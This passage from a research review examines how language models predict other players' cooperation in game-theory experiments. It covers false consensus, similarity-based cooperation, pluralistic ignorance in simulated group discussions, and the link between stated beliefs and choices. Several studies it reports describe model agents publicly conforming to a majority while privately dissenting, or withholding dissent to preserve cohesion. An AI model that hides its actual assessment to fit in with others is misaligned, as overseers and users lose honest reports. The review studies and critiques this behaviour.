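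Projection also makes any link between beliefs and choices harder to interpret. Dhami, Wei and al-Nowaihi (2016), in *Public goods games and psychological utility*, discuss earlier studies in which people gave more when they thought their partner expected more. In a later experiment, other researchers told each player what their partner expected, and the link disappeared. The players in the earlier studies may have decided how much to give and then assumed their partner expected that amount. But when Dhami and colleagues told players what their partners expected in a public goods game, the link remained, so projection does not explain all of it there.

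### Competitors who expect competition

Under false consensus, players expect others to cooperate or compete as they do themselves. Kelley and Stahelski (1970), in *Social interaction basis of cooperators' and competitors' beliefs about others*, found a less symmetrical pattern in earlier prisoner's dilemma experiments. They inferred that competitors believe other people are all competitive, while cooperators believe that some are cooperative and others competitive.

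Their explanation is that the two types have different experiences. Suppose that half of a population always defects and half plays tit-for-tat. A tit-for-tat player who meets many partners sees steady cooperation from some and steady defection from others. A player who always defects sees nearly everyone defect, because tit-for-tat players cooperate once and then retaliate. The defector's belief fairly describes how others behave towards defectors, but it is wrong about how they would respond to cooperation. The same kind of one-sided feedback can keep people cynical in trust games.

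The pattern may not be general. Schlenker and Goldman (1978), in *Cooperators and Competitors in Conflict*, note that some data seem to contradict the psychological model's basic predictions. That model also cannot explain a language model's forecast in a one-shot game, because a language model that starts each game with an empty history has never provoked anyone. At most, its training text could contain the conclusions that competitive people drew from their own experience.

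### The first tests on language models

Choi, Hong and Kim (2024), in *People will agree what I think*, gave the four stories from 1977 to GPT-4, Claude 3 Opus, LLaMA 2 and Mixtral. Each model played 40 student characters who differed in name, gender and nationality. When the models could choose freely, they usually made the same choice for nearly every character, so there was no group with the opposite choice for comparison. The researchers therefore told the model which option it had chosen and asked what percentage of people would agree. The table gives the gap between the two groups' estimates for the same option, in percentage points.

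| Story | Students in 1977 | GPT-4 | Claude 3 | LLaMA 2 | Mixtral |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Write a term paper alone or in a group | 21.5 | 0.3 | 20.0 | 11.3 | 0.9 |
| Appear in a supermarket's advertisement or refuse | 18.3 | 8.3 | 25.5 | 1.0 | 40.5 |
| Pay a traffic fine or contest it | 20.1 | 2.5 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 9.3 |
| Vote for or against spending on space | 8.9 | 20.0 | 9.1 | 17.8 | 3.3 |

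(For the space story, Choi and colleagues give the human gap as 17.2 points, but this is the average over all four stories in the 1977 paper.)

Twelve of the 16 gaps in the models' estimates were statistically significant, and the models' average gaps ranged from 8 to 14 points, compared with 17 for the students. The significance tests probably overstate the strength of the evidence, because the temperature was zero and the 40 characters were nearly alike. Only one gap, Mixtral's 40.5 points, exceeds the 33 points that a single observation can justify. The experiment therefore established a consensus effect, but to establish a false one in Engelmann and Strobel's sense, it would also have had to test how much someone else's choice changed the estimates.

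It is also unclear why a choice that the model never made would affect its estimate. The model may have treated the choice as evidence, imitated a student with the human bias, or favoured whichever option the prompt had endorsed. In a second study, Choi and colleagues added text to the supermarket story before asking for the estimate, and the results suggest that this text mattered a great deal. Arguments against the character's choice reversed the effect in all four models, and Claude 3's gap went from 25.5 points to −29.5. An irrelevant passage raised GPT-4's gap from 8.3 to 19.5 and LLaMA 2's from 1 to 37, which should not happen if the estimates were based on evidence.

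Written reasoning often reduced the effect. When Claude 3 reasoned step by step about the supermarket story, its gap fell from about 25 points to 6.6, and to 2.3 when it also reviewed its reasoning. Step-by-step reasoning cut GPT-4's gap on the space story from 20 points to 0.3, but it left the gap on the supermarket story unchanged, and adding the review raised that gap to 24.5. All four models are now old, so these results are better evidence about how to test for the effect than about how large it is today.

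A more recent experiment avoids the main weakness of planted choices. Li, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Mind or Message?*, had models negotiate job offers and supply contracts over five issues, with each side holding a private table of how many points each issue was worth. The researchers then gave the transcripts to a model that had not taken part, along with its own points table, which either matched or inverted the priorities of the negotiator it had to judge.

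The model correctly identified the negotiator's top priority 66.6 per cent of the time with the matching table and 51.6 per cent with the inverted table. The transcripts were identical, and the researchers had assigned the tables, so the model's own priorities were no evidence about the negotiator's. Dawes's defence therefore does not apply to this projection. Rewriting the negotiator's messages in a different tone changed accuracy by only 5.3 points, and describing the negotiator as senior or junior did not change it. However, Li and colleagues used only one model as the reader and asked about priorities in a negotiation, so a similar test with forecasts of cooperation remains to be done.

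### Cooperators and defectors among the models

In the experiment by Lu and colleagues, GPT-4o's forecasts were all on the same side of 50 per cent as its own choices, and they were close to what Dawes's calculation would give. They at first look like the opposite of false consensus because GPT-4o nearly always cooperated but expected much less cooperation from others. By Dawes's calculation, a player who knew only its own choice would expect 67 per cent of others to cooperate if it cooperated itself, and 33 per cent if it did not. On the six questions where GPT-4o nearly always cooperated, shared or accepted, it expected between 53 and 67 per cent of others to do the same. On the question where it almost never cooperated, it expected 33 per cent of others to cooperate.

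The match is limited evidence of projection, because the calculation makes the same prediction for six of the seven questions. Assuming that most people are fairly decent would fit those six about as well. The results of rewording the instructions and retraining GPT-4o, described earlier, are more direct evidence, because the forecast changed along with the model's own behaviour. But GPT-4o may have misread the reworded instructions, and the training may have changed the choice and the forecast separately.

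If GPT-4o was projecting its own choice onto people, it gave that choice too much weight. The published experiments on these games contain thousands of human choices, many of which were probably in its training text. One more choice should hardly change an estimate based on even a small part of that evidence.

The human averages in the same experiment can't show whether people projected their own choices onto others. People cooperated as first movers 30 per cent of the time and expected a rate of 33 per cent, so their predictions were close on average. However, the average would also be 33 per cent if cooperators expected 50 per cent and defectors expected 26. Comparing the expectations of cooperators and defectors would reveal such a difference, but GPT-4o defected too rarely for the same comparison.

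The two small reasoning models, o3-mini and o4-mini, defected and expected others to defect. They may have decided to defect and then assumed that others were like them. Or they may have used what economists call equilibrium reasoning, working out that a selfish player should defect and applying that conclusion to themselves and everyone else. o3-mini's forecast of 11 per cent cooperation among first movers fits equilibrium reasoning better, because it is much lower than the 33 per cent that a single defection would justify. But a model that assumed the others were very similar to itself would also forecast so little cooperation.

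A private bonus would help distinguish projection from equilibrium reasoning. In one of Lu and colleagues' versions of the game, the payoffs were T = 90, R = 55, P = 20 and S = 10. With both players moving at the same time, the experimenter could offer the model 40 extra points for cooperating and tell it that the other player has no such offer and does not know about it. Cooperating would then earn the model more whatever the other player does (95 instead of 90, or 50 instead of 20). A model that uses equilibrium reasoning should switch to cooperation while still expecting the other player to defect. If its forecast of the other player's cooperation also rises, it is projecting wrongly, because the bonus gives the other player no reason to cooperate. Asking half of the models for the forecast before the choice would show whether the forecast depends on having already stated a choice.

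### Predicting a copy

When the other player is a copy of the same model with the same prompt, projection is usually correct. GPT-4o cooperated as first mover in 97 per cent of runs, so two separate runs would make the same choice 94 per cent of the time (0.97² + 0.03²). If "the other subjects" in Lu and colleagues' prompt were copies, then GPT-4o gave its own choice far too little weight when it forecast 53 per cent.

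Copies of the same model may choose differently. If a model cooperates at random half the time, one copy's choice does not help predict another's. Copies may also behave very differently if their prompts differ, for example if one is told to maximise its own payoff and another to help the group.

A model's own choice can also be evidence about models from other companies. *The One-Word Census* (2026) asked 105 models from more than twenty laboratories short questions with many acceptable answers. When asked to name a tree, they answered "oak" 95 per cent of the time. A model that answered "oak" and assumed the others would too would usually have been right. The same assumption would be unsafe in a social dilemma, where some models cooperate far more often than others.

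Two models can agree on how likely a copy is to match their choice in a prisoner's dilemma and still choose differently, because they may follow different decision theories. Causal decision theory considers only what a choice can bring about. Defecting earns more whatever the copy does, so this theory recommends defection even against an exact copy. Evidential decision theory judges each choice by the outcome to expect given that choice. The copy has probably made the same choice as the model, and mutual cooperation earns more than mutual defection, so this theory recommends cooperation.

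### The similarity equilibrium

*Do LLMs Take Care of Their Own?* extends evidential reasoning to players who are similar but not identical. Let b be the probability that, if one player switches strategy, the other makes the same switch. In a similarity equilibrium, both players use the same strategy and neither expects to gain by switching, given b.

Take a prisoner's dilemma with T = 3, R = 2, P = 1 and S = 0. If both players defect, each gets 1. A player who considers switching to cooperation expects the other to switch too with probability b, which would bring 2, and otherwise to keep defecting, which would bring 0. The expected payoff is 2b, so switching pays if b is above one half. Now suppose that both cooperate and each gets 2. A player who switches to defection gets 1 if the other follows and 3 if not, for an expected payoff of

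b × 1 + (1 − b) × 3 = 3 − 2b

This is less than 2 when b is above one half. Above that value, mutual cooperation is the only similarity equilibrium, and below it mutual defection is stable. When b is 0, no player follows another's switch, and the concept becomes the Nash equilibrium, where no player can gain by changing strategy alone. When b is 1, the players are exact copies and choose whichever shared strategy is best for both.

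### Telling models how similar they are

In experiments from August 2026, the same researchers told nine models how similar they were to the other player, on a scale from 0 to 100 per cent, and had them play five games. In the prisoner's dilemma, every model except GPT-4o defected essentially every time when the prompt did not mention similarity. The table shows their behaviour when the prompt did mention it, based on ten runs per similarity score.

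| Models | Cooperation as the similarity score rises from 0 to 100 per cent |
|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash, Grok 4.20, DeepSeek V4 Pro, Kimi K2.6, Gemma 4 31B, Qwen 3.5 27B | Rises from 0 to 100 per cent, and becomes complete at a score between 60 and 80 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | Peaks at 70 per cent at a score of 80, then falls back to 0 |
| GPT-5.4 mini | Stays at 0 |
| GPT-4o | Mixes both choices at every score and rises slowly |

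The models' written reasoning suggests that they cooperated mainly for their own benefit. They often considered their own payoff, whatever the score, and rarely considered joint welfare. As the score rose, they argued more often that similar players will choose alike. GPT-5.4 mini tended to treat the other player as a separate decision-maker it could not influence, so it defected even at a score of 100 per cent, as causal decision theory recommends.

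The six models that responded most regularly reached full cooperation at similarity scores somewhat above the threshold of 50 per cent. One reason may be that a similarity score does not specify what the other player does when it fails to match. Most models assumed that it would defect, which gives the 50 per cent threshold. A few assumed that it would do the opposite of what they did. In that case, at similarity b, cooperating brings 2b on average and defecting brings 3 − 2b, so cooperating is better only above 75 per cent. The models also cooperated less in the public goods game, which had more than one other player, although the theoretical threshold was the same.

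The researchers had invented these scores, so they next told the models that the scores came from particular tests. Which test they named made little difference, even when it consisted of coin tosses or die rolls. Only DeepSeek and Gemma recognised that agreement on random numbers is no evidence about the other player, and even they sometimes cooperated when the score was 100 per cent. Gemini and Claude responded to the meaningless scores much as they did to the others. This is close to a truly false consensus, because the models expected another player to choose as they did on the basis of irrelevant evidence.

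The researchers also calculated real scores for five of the models. Scores based on how often two models gave the same answers to moral questions were high, and the models achieved about 72 per cent of the possible gain from cooperation. Scores based on agreement on Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard expert questions, were much lower, and the models almost always defected. But when the models judged their similarity by reading each other's answers and explanations for the same questions, they gave much higher scores and achieved about 62 per cent of the possible gain. Overestimating their similarity helped these models on average, but a model that cooperates because of such a score still gets nothing against GPT-5.4 mini if that model defects, as it did at every invented score.

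## Pluralistic ignorance, or following a norm that most privately reject

In pluralistic ignorance, most people privately reject a norm but hide their view to fit in, which makes the norm look more widely supported than it is. The social psychologist Floyd Allport introduced the idea about a century ago, according to *A century of pluralistic ignorance* (2023). Language models can follow a group in public while giving a different answer in private, but it is much less clear that they do so because they misjudge what the rest of the group thinks.

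### Private rejection, public support and a false belief

A group is in pluralistic ignorance if most members privately reject a norm, most follow it in public, and most wrongly believe that the others support it. In *The Evolution of Pluralistic Ignorance*, Lütz and Wardil (2024) argue that people whose private and public opinions differ should be counted only if they have also misread the group's norm. Some earlier models count them without this requirement. For example, after a difficult lecture nobody asks a question, and each confused student takes the silence to mean that the others understood.

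Pluralistic ignorance differs from ordinary conformity because it involves a false belief about what others privately think. Someone who goes along with a group whose members mean what they say hasn't misjudged them. Sycophancy, a chatbot's habit of agreeing with its user, doesn't require a group, and the user has often stated the opinion openly. False consensus is only a belief, so people can overestimate how many others agree with them without hiding their own views.

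The same person can nevertheless show both false consensus and pluralistic ignorance. Suppose 70 per cent of a town would pay towards a new park. Residents who would pay estimate that 45 per cent of the town would, while those who would not pay estimate 25 per cent. The willing residents give the higher estimate, which is a false consensus effect as Ross and colleagues defined it. But their estimate is still 25 points too low, so they wrongly believe they are in the minority.

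People also misjudge others' opinions on climate change. *What Drives Inaction on Climate Change?* (Fallucchi, Fares and Manzoni, 2025) describes an Australian survey in which climate sceptics believed that nearly half the population shared their view, when only 7.2 per cent did. People who wanted climate action underestimated how many others wanted it.

### Correcting beliefs about drinking and women's work

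The best-known example is drinking at American universities. Prentice and Miller (1993) asked students from all four years how comfortable they and others were with drinking on campus. On average, students rated themselves as less comfortable than both the average student and their own friends. Students can't, on average, be less comfortable than the average student, so they must have either misjudged the others or understated their own comfort. They also overestimated how much other students agreed with one another. Male students' private attitudes later moved towards the position they had wrongly attributed to the average student, so a false belief about a group can gradually become true.

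If a false belief helps sustain a norm, correcting the belief should weaken the norm. Schroeder and Prentice (1998), in *Exposing Pluralistic Ignorance to Reduce Alcohol Use Among College Students*, tested this by randomly assigning 452 new Princeton students to one of two kinds of hour-long discussion. One presented evidence that students misjudge each other's comfort with drinking, and the other covered how to make responsible personal decisions about alcohol. In a subsample surveyed four to six months later, students who had learned about the misperception reported drinking significantly less than the others.

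The students may have learned that the typical student was less comfortable with drinking than they had thought, or they may have felt less obliged to behave like the typical student. Schroeder and Prentice's additional measures suggest that they felt less obliged. But the students reported their own drinking, and those who had heard a discussion of hidden discomfort may have become more willing to report moderate drinking.

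Bursztyn, González and Yanagizawa-Drott (2020) studied misperceived norms about women working outside the home in Saudi Arabia. *Everyone Conforms, No One Believes* (YS, 2026), a study of language models, cites their work as evidence that people quickly change their behaviour once they learn what others privately think.

### The climate perception gap

For its World Poll in 2021 and 2022, Gallup asked nearly 130,000 people in 125 countries whether they would give 1 per cent of their household income every month to fight global warming. Worldwide, 69 per cent said yes, but on average people expected only 43 per cent of others in their country to say yes. The average estimate was too low in every country.

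Of the human cases, this is the closest to cynicism in a social dilemma, because the question is about paying into a common good. The belief error of −26 percentage points is almost as large as the errors in the trust games described earlier. A pull towards the middle of the scale can't explain it, because the average estimate and the true figure are on opposite sides of 50%.

As in Sternal's study, some of the apparent cynics may have been predicting what others would pay, not what others would say in a survey. Survey answers are somewhat related to behaviour, though. In an American sample, people who said they would contribute gave 43 per cent more to a climate charity than those who said they would not.

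According to Fallucchi and colleagues, people's own willingness is nearly half a percentage point higher for each extra point of willingness they expect from others. If the expectation caused all of that difference, correcting the 26-point error would raise willingness by about 12 points. Some of the correlation probably arises because willing people assume that others are like them. But when experimenters showed participants the true figures, donations and support for climate policy both rose, particularly among sceptics.

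The survey shows that most people privately hold a view and that people are wrong about how common it is, but it did not observe people publicly following a norm of doing nothing. Staying silent may be one way of following that norm. Fallucchi and colleagues cite a survey in which 57 per cent of Americans said they rarely or never talked about global warming, which leaves their neighbours little evidence of what they think.

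### Twenty agents and one open dissenter

YS tested whether groups of language models can fall into pluralistic ignorance, using 100 scenarios in ten areas, such as workplace rules, campus life and politics. YS wrote one scenario for each area, and GPT-5.4 wrote the other 90. Each scenario had 20 agents, all running on the same model under different names. The prompts gave 16 agents a private belief against a policy and four a belief in favour. The opponents' prompt also described who had endorsed the policy, explained why most people seemed to support it, and told the agent to share its thoughts "while fitting in".

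Eight randomly chosen agents spoke in each of two rounds. The program then inserted a message from a dissenter, who voiced serious concerns about the policy and asked whether anyone else felt the same way. Ten agents then spoke in each of two more rounds.

A keyword count scored every statement from −1 (strongly against the policy) to +1 (strongly for it), and opponents counted as conforming if their statements scored zero or higher. YS counted a scenario as pluralistic ignorance if more than half of the opponents conformed, and as a cascade if the share who spoke against the policy rose by more than 30 percentage points after the dissenter's message. The table also shows conformity when the prompt left out both the explanation of why others seemed supportive and the goal of fitting in.

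| Model | Conformity, full prompt (%) | Conformity, both lines removed (%) | Scenarios with a cascade, full prompt (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 64.2 | 53.3 | 14 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 79.0 | 89.3 | 15 |
| Qwen3 235B | 81.6 | 69.1 | 26 |
| GPT-4o | 86.9 | 66.1 | 48 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 89.5 | 70.1 | 6 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 91.9 | 83.5 | 10 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 92.1 | 52.4 | 9 |
| Kimi-K2.7 | 93.7 | 91.6 | 0 |

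Conformity averaged 96 per cent in scenarios about social relationships and 78 per cent in those about politics. The authority behind a policy made little difference, as agents conformed about as much when a few peers had casually mentioned the policy as when a chief executive had ordered it.

A cascade by this measure does not require most opponents to speak out. Kimi's opponents spoke against the policy about 6 per cent of the time, so a rise to 37 per cent would have counted. GPT-4o-mini's opponents needed to reach about 66 per cent. GPT-4o had by far the most cascades, but its average conformity fell only to 58 per cent, so most of its opponents still conformed.

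YS concludes that simulated societies may be more stable than human ones, where a single dissenter can start a rapid collapse. The comparison relies on famous cases such as the fall of the Berlin Wall, which people remember because the cascade happened. YS did not run the same scenarios with people. However, Schroeder and Prentice cite Asch's laboratory finding that a single alternative view sharply reduces conformity, which suggests that one dissenter does matter.

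Lütz and Wardil show how much can depend on the weight that others give to the first dissenter. In their simulations, a group of 20 starts out silent. After one member has spoken up, the next member who imitates the group also speaks up with probability

(1/20)^(1 − γ)

where γ is the influence of the first few dissenters. If γ is 0.2, the probability is 9 per cent, and if γ is 0.9, it is 74 per cent. Willingness to speak up dies out of the simulated population when γ is low. Two populations with the same private opinions can therefore react very differently to one dissenter, as GPT-4o and Kimi did.

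### Whether the agents were mistaken about each other

YS assigned the agents' opinions so that a majority privately opposed each policy. The experiment shows how a model plays a person who objects to a policy, even though the model itself may not object. Before the discussion, YS asked each agent in private what it truly thought, but it reports no figures for the answers. The prompt also labelled the assigned opinion "YOUR PRIVATE BELIEF", which a model could take as a reason not to voice it.

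The measure of public compliance raises a different doubt because it counts neutral statements as conforming, which could inflate the rates. In a scenario about banning petrol leaf blowers, the opponents privately find the goal understandable but the timetable too fast. An agent could say exactly that, get a neutral score and be counted as conforming. However, when people judged the statements from 100 GPT-4o-mini scenarios, they found more conformity than the keyword count did (70 per cent against 58). The scoring rule therefore probably doesn't explain the high rates, although YS made this check only on the model that conformed least.

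The mistaken belief is the hardest part to establish, because the prompt had told opponents that others seemed to support the policy. An appendix to YS reports that, after the discussion, opponents played by three models were asked what percentage of the group privately opposed the policy. The true figure was 80 per cent. The last column of the table roughly estimates, from the conformity rates, the share of the group that an agent would have heard speaking against the policy.

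| Model | Average estimate of private opposition (%) | Agents estimating less than half (%) | Opposition voiced in the discussion (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 66.1 | 15.1 | 29 |
| GPT-4o | 49.4 | 58.1 | 10 |
| Kimi-K2.7 | 41.7 | 0.1 | 5 |

All three average estimates are too low, which YS takes as confirmation of pluralistic ignorance. But 85 per cent of the GPT-4o-mini agents thought that at least half the group shared their opposition, and most conformed anyway. Only GPT-4o clearly fits the definition, since 58 per cent of its agents believed that supporters were the majority. The figures for Kimi contradict each other. If 99.9 per cent of its agents had estimated 50 per cent or more, the average would be at least 49.95 per cent, but the reported average is lower. YS did not collect these estimates from the other five models.

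The agents also didn't simply believe what they heard, since a GPT-4o agent that took the discussion at face value would have estimated opposition at about 10 per cent, and the average estimate was 49. The agents may have understood that others were hiding their views, or they may have assumed that others shared their own assigned opinion. Some may just have given an answer near the middle of the scale.

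In response to the worry about the prompt, YS reports that conformity persisted without the two lines, at 52 to 92 per cent. This is good evidence that the models don't need explicit instructions to fit in. It is weaker evidence that the conformity emerged from the conversation alone, because the description of who had endorsed the policy apparently stayed in the prompt. In the leaf blower scenario, that description includes praise for the ban from several well-known residents and a warning that opponents could look "anti-environment". The four supporters, whose role was to voice genuine support, also seem to have remained. YS reports no estimates of private opposition for these runs, so they can't show that a false belief caused the conformity.

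Correcting the belief would be a more direct test. In one variation, the dissenter announced that an anonymous poll had found 80 per cent of the group privately opposed. If agents conform because they think they are alone, this message should make them more willing to speak. Llama produced more cascades than after the ordinary dissenting message (36 per cent of scenarios, up from 9). GPT-4o produced fewer (25 per cent, down from 48), as did GPT-4o-mini (8 per cent, down from 14), and Kimi still produced none. A vaguer message, in which the dissenter mentioned having spoken privately to several people with the same concerns, produced more cascades than the poll for GPT-4o (64 per cent) and Llama (47 per cent). The agents may not have believed the poll. Asking for their estimates again after the announcement would have shown whether their beliefs changed without a change in behaviour.

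### Decisions that models make for themselves

Sheshanarayana, Pal and colleagues (2026), in *Phantom Consensus*, used the models' own private judgements instead of assigned ones. They gave nine models 480 professional decisions, such as whether a bank should approve an unusual transfer. The options were to proceed, block or send the case for review. Four copies of a model first decided separately. They then read comments attributed to one another, which the researchers had prepared in advance to hint at a wrong option without stating a vote. After reading them, each copy made a public decision and guessed what the others privately believed.

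In 5 to 39 per cent of scenarios, depending on the model, at least three of the four copies decided correctly in private and at least three then publicly chose the option that the comments hinted at. The copies guessed the others' private decisions wrongly 56 to 77 per cent of the time. This resembles pluralistic ignorance, but the researchers acknowledge that these totals do not show whether the same agents made both mistakes, or whether one caused the other. The models that misjudged their peers most often were not the ones that switched most often. Gemini 3.5 Flash had the highest rate of wrong guesses, at 77 per cent, but switched from the right decision to the hinted one in only 11 per cent of cases, while Qwen 2.5 7B had the lowest, at 56 per cent, and switched in 42 per cent.

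The wrong guesses are also weak evidence of how models misread each other, because the copies had not written the comments. Agents were prompted to base their estimates only on those comments, so even an agent that understood the hints perfectly would get the answer wrong.

The comments may also have changed the copies' minds. If so, their public decisions matched their new private views. Sheshanarayana and colleagues did not check this by asking for a private decision after the copies had read the comments. *Believed but Not Said* (Huang, Zou and colleagues, 2026) shows that discussion can change agents' private answers more than their public ones, which is the reverse of hiding dissent behind agreement. Ten agents discussed a factual question while three of them kept asserting a false answer. The other seven gave the false answer in private in 51.6 per cent of their turns but endorsed it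 publicly in only 19.7 per cent.

Mansuri, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-agent discussion gains less when dissent is withheld*, asked agents for a private answer in every round. Some agents disagreed with the majority in private and then stated the majority's answer in public. They did this less when prompted to answer honestly and more when prompted to value cohesion. Mansuri and colleagues treat the private answer as a measurement and do not claim that it is what the model believes, a caution that applies to every experiment of this kind.

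In eight of the nine models in *Phantom Consensus*, telling the copies what the others had decided in private restored the right answer in at least 82 per cent of the decisions that had gone from right to wrong. But those private decisions were usually correct, so learning them gave an agent good evidence about the case as well as correcting its view of the group.

### The missing experiment with a game

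None of these experiments was a social dilemma. The equivalent in a game would be a group of models that are willing to cooperate if others do, but that all defect because each thinks the others are unwilling. Fallucchi and colleagues set out a model of how people could get stuck in this way. In one version, a player's utility is

Uᵢ = ln(w − gᵢ) + rG − θ × max(0, βᵢ − gᵢ)

where w is the number of tokens the player starts with, gᵢ is what the player gives, G is the group's total and r is the return on each token. The player also feels guilty about giving less than βᵢ, the amount they think others expect of them, and θ is the strength of that guilt.

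Suppose w = 10, r = 0.1 and θ = 0.4. As long as the player has given less than others seem to expect, another token is worth 0.5 (0.1 from the pool and 0.4 in avoided guilt). The loss from keeping less is 1/(10 − g) per token, which reaches 0.5 when g is 8. The player therefore gives what others seem to expect, up to 8 tokens. Ten such players who think the others expect 8 will all give 8, and each ends with a utility of 8.7. If they think the others expect nothing, they all give nothing and end with 2.3.

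Comparing only expected and actual contributions would not reveal pluralistic ignorance in a group stuck at zero contributions. Each player expects the others to give nothing, and they do give nothing, so the measured belief error is zero and the players do not appear cynical. But they underestimate what the others would be willing to give.

An experimenter would therefore need to measure willingness separately, using the strategy method and without assigning the models any attitude. Each model would fill in its table knowing that the other players were copies of itself, then predict both what the copies would actually give and how they had filled in the same table. After several rounds of play, the experimenter would show half of the players the true tables and give the rest irrelevant information. Pluralistic ignorance would show up as generous tables, low predictions of the others' tables,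 and low contributions that rise once the players see the true tables. If contributions stayed low after the correction, the false belief probably hadn't been keeping them low.

The models in Lu and colleagues' games do not show pluralistic ignorance, because the two small reasoning models were not privately willing to cooperate and GPT-4o cooperated even though it expected only modest cooperation from others. The largest Qwen 2.5 model in Teo's experiments is a better candidate, because it gave more when the others gave more. Such a model could keep giving little if it began by expecting little from others.

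## Whether a model's stated beliefs guide its choices

A false belief about others can lower a model's contributions only if those contributions depend on the belief. Zheng, Yao and colleagues (2026), in *Bias Cascade*, give an example in which people and a model hold identical beliefs. A change in conditions raises the share of each group that thinks cooperation is worthwhile from 25 to 75 per cent. The people cooperate only if they think it is worthwhile, so their cooperation rate also rises from 25 to 75 per cent. The model cooperates whatever it believes, so its rate stays at 100 per cent.

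A model's "belief" about another player can mean what it states when asked, what researchers can decode from its activations (the numbers the network computes as it processes a prompt), or the expectation that would explain its choices. Choices alone are weak evidence of belief, because a player can make them without expecting anything. De Melo and colleagues fitted simple rules to models' moves and called this a belief learning analysis. Against exploitative opponents, the newer models mostly fitted tit-for-tat, a rule of copying the opponent's last move that a player can follow without forecasting the next one.

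### Expectations and choices in a repeated game

De Melo and colleagues also directly compared the models' choices with their ratings, before each new round, of how likely the counterpart was to cooperate. Each game had 20 rounds, and the counterpart followed a script. The "generous" script always rewarded cooperation and was lenient towards defection, while the "extortionate" script cooperated only enough to keep the other player cooperating. The researchers also varied the counterpart's reputation and the emotions on its computer-generated face.

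The older models were Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Gemini 2.0 Flash and GPT-4o, and the newer, reasoning models were Claude Sonnet 4.6, Gemini 3 Flash and GPT-5.2. The researchers conclude that the older models' choices followed their expectations, while the newer models' choices did so less. The table gives the size of each factor's effect as partial eta-squared, the share of the variation that a factor explains once the other factors' effects are set aside. (The figures for the older models include human players from an earlier study.)

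| Factor | Older models: expectation / choice | Newer models: expectation / choice |
|---|---|---|
| Counterpart's script | 0.54 / 0.56 | 0.86 / 0.84 |
| Reputation | 0.14 / 0.18 | 0.30 / 0.25 |
| Facial emotion | 0.08 / 0.04 | 0.10 / 0.003 |

The script and the reputation changed the newer models' choices about as much as they changed the models' expectations. Only the faces changed these models' expectations without having much effect on their choices. This could be sensible, since the counterpart's moves were better evidence than its face.

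Stated beliefs and choices differ more sharply in the last round. The next table covers games against generous counterparts, with ratings rescaled to 0–100. Each figure is an average over the combinations of reputation and emotion, with the lowest and highest values in brackets.

| Player | Expected cooperation | Own cooperation (%) |
|---|---|---|
| People | 67 (59–72) | 52 (39–68) |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 98 (91–100) | 100 |
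| GPT-4o | 75 (38–100) | 72 (5–100) |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 70 (40–99) | 73 (41–100) |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 89 (77–98) | 100 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 79 (25–100) | 61 (0–100) |
| GPT-5.2 | 53 (16–88) | 0 |

GPT-5.2 never cooperated in the last round, even where its average rating was 88. A player who wants only points doesn't need to predict the counterpart's choice in that round, just as in a one-shot game. GPT-5.2 may still have used its expectations in earlier rounds, when defecting could make the counterpart less likely to cooperate later. People cooperated less than they expected others to, as the Zurich students did in the public goods game.

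The table does not show a clear difference between generations. Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet both cooperated in every final round, whatever they expected. Gemini 3 Flash's cooperation closely followed its expectations, with a correlation of 0.95 across the nine combinations, compared with 0.97 for Gemini 2.0 Flash.

Letting a belief about the other player guide a choice can also be a mistake. In another game, de Melo and colleagues changed the payoffs so that cooperating earned more whatever the counterpart did (8 instead of 7, or 7 instead of 3). The older models still cooperated only about 60 per cent of the time. GPT-4o, for example, reasoned that defection was safer against a counterpart with a competitive reputation. The newer models always cooperated. In the repeated dilemma, a model can have good reason to choose against its forecast, because cooperating now may encourage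 the other player to cooperate later. With 19 rounds left, Gemini 3 Flash wrote that it expected retaliation but would cooperate to show that it was willing to.

The comparison between generations has other weaknesses. The newer models had to explain every choice, while the older ones did not in the main runs, and the generations also differ in training. All the models stated an expectation just before choosing, which may have strengthened the link between expectation and choice. Running the same games without asking for an expectation would show whether it did.

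### Wrong beliefs and unused beliefs

A model's stated belief can be inaccurate or fail to influence its choice, and these two faults need separate tests. In *Confident at the moment of action*, Joshi (2026) used a chess variant in which players can secretly transfer royal status from one piece to another and win by capturing the opponent's royal piece. On every turn, the model gave its move and its probabilities for where the opponent's royal piece was in a single reply.

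Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite made 62 captures on squares where it had put the chance of finding the royal piece above 50 per cent, and it found the piece once. Four other configurations, including GPT-5 mini and Gemini 3.1 Pro, found it in 14 to 50 per cent of such captures, but each made only 8 to 24 of them.

These figures measure accuracy and do not show that the model's beliefs guided its captures. To test that, Joshi looked at 91 captures by Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite on turns when it had named at least two candidate squares. The captured piece was on a named square in 26 per cent of cases, compared with 29 per cent when the data were randomly shuffled. The model seems to have captured pieces mainly for ordinary tactical reasons. It won one game by capturing a piece that it had given no chance of being royal.

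The task may have been too hard for any player, since even a purpose-built tracking program did not reliably beat spreading the probability evenly over all the pieces. That would explain why the model did not find the royal piece, but not why it was confident. The model was also asked to list only a few candidates, so it may still have given some probability to squares it did not list. In a social dilemma, too, a good result does not prove that the forecast was right.

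### Belief before choice in written reasoning

*Tracking Representations in LLM Reasoning Traces for Iterated Games* examines how belief and choice develop within a single round. A small reasoning model, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-14B, played 250 prisoner's dilemma games of 30 rounds each. Each programmed opponent always cooperated, always defected, chose at random, played tit-for-tat, or played "grim" (the trigger strategy from Skyrms's example). The prompt showed at most the last ten rounds and stated that there was a 70 per cent chance of another round.

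The researchers cut off the model's reasoning after each sentence and added a multiple-choice question about either the opponent's type or the model's next move. They recorded the probability of each answer letter to track how the model's belief and its intended move changed during each round. In round 14 of a game against the constant cooperator, the model's belief settled around the 34th sentence, when it concluded that the opponent had always cooperated. The probability of defecting rose sharply within about five sentences after that.

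The model's belief typically settled before its choice. Depending on the opponent, the belief reached its final value between 29 and 88 per cent of the way through the reasoning, while the choice was not settled until 98 per cent. Changes in belief also predicted later changes in the choice better than changes in the choice predicted later changes in belief. These results count against the idea that the model chose first and then made up a belief to match, as a player who projects its own choice onto others would.

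However, the prompt may have produced this order, because it told the model to think first about what the opponent was likely to do and then about which action best served its own long-run interest. Both curves could also depend on something earlier, such as how the model read the history.

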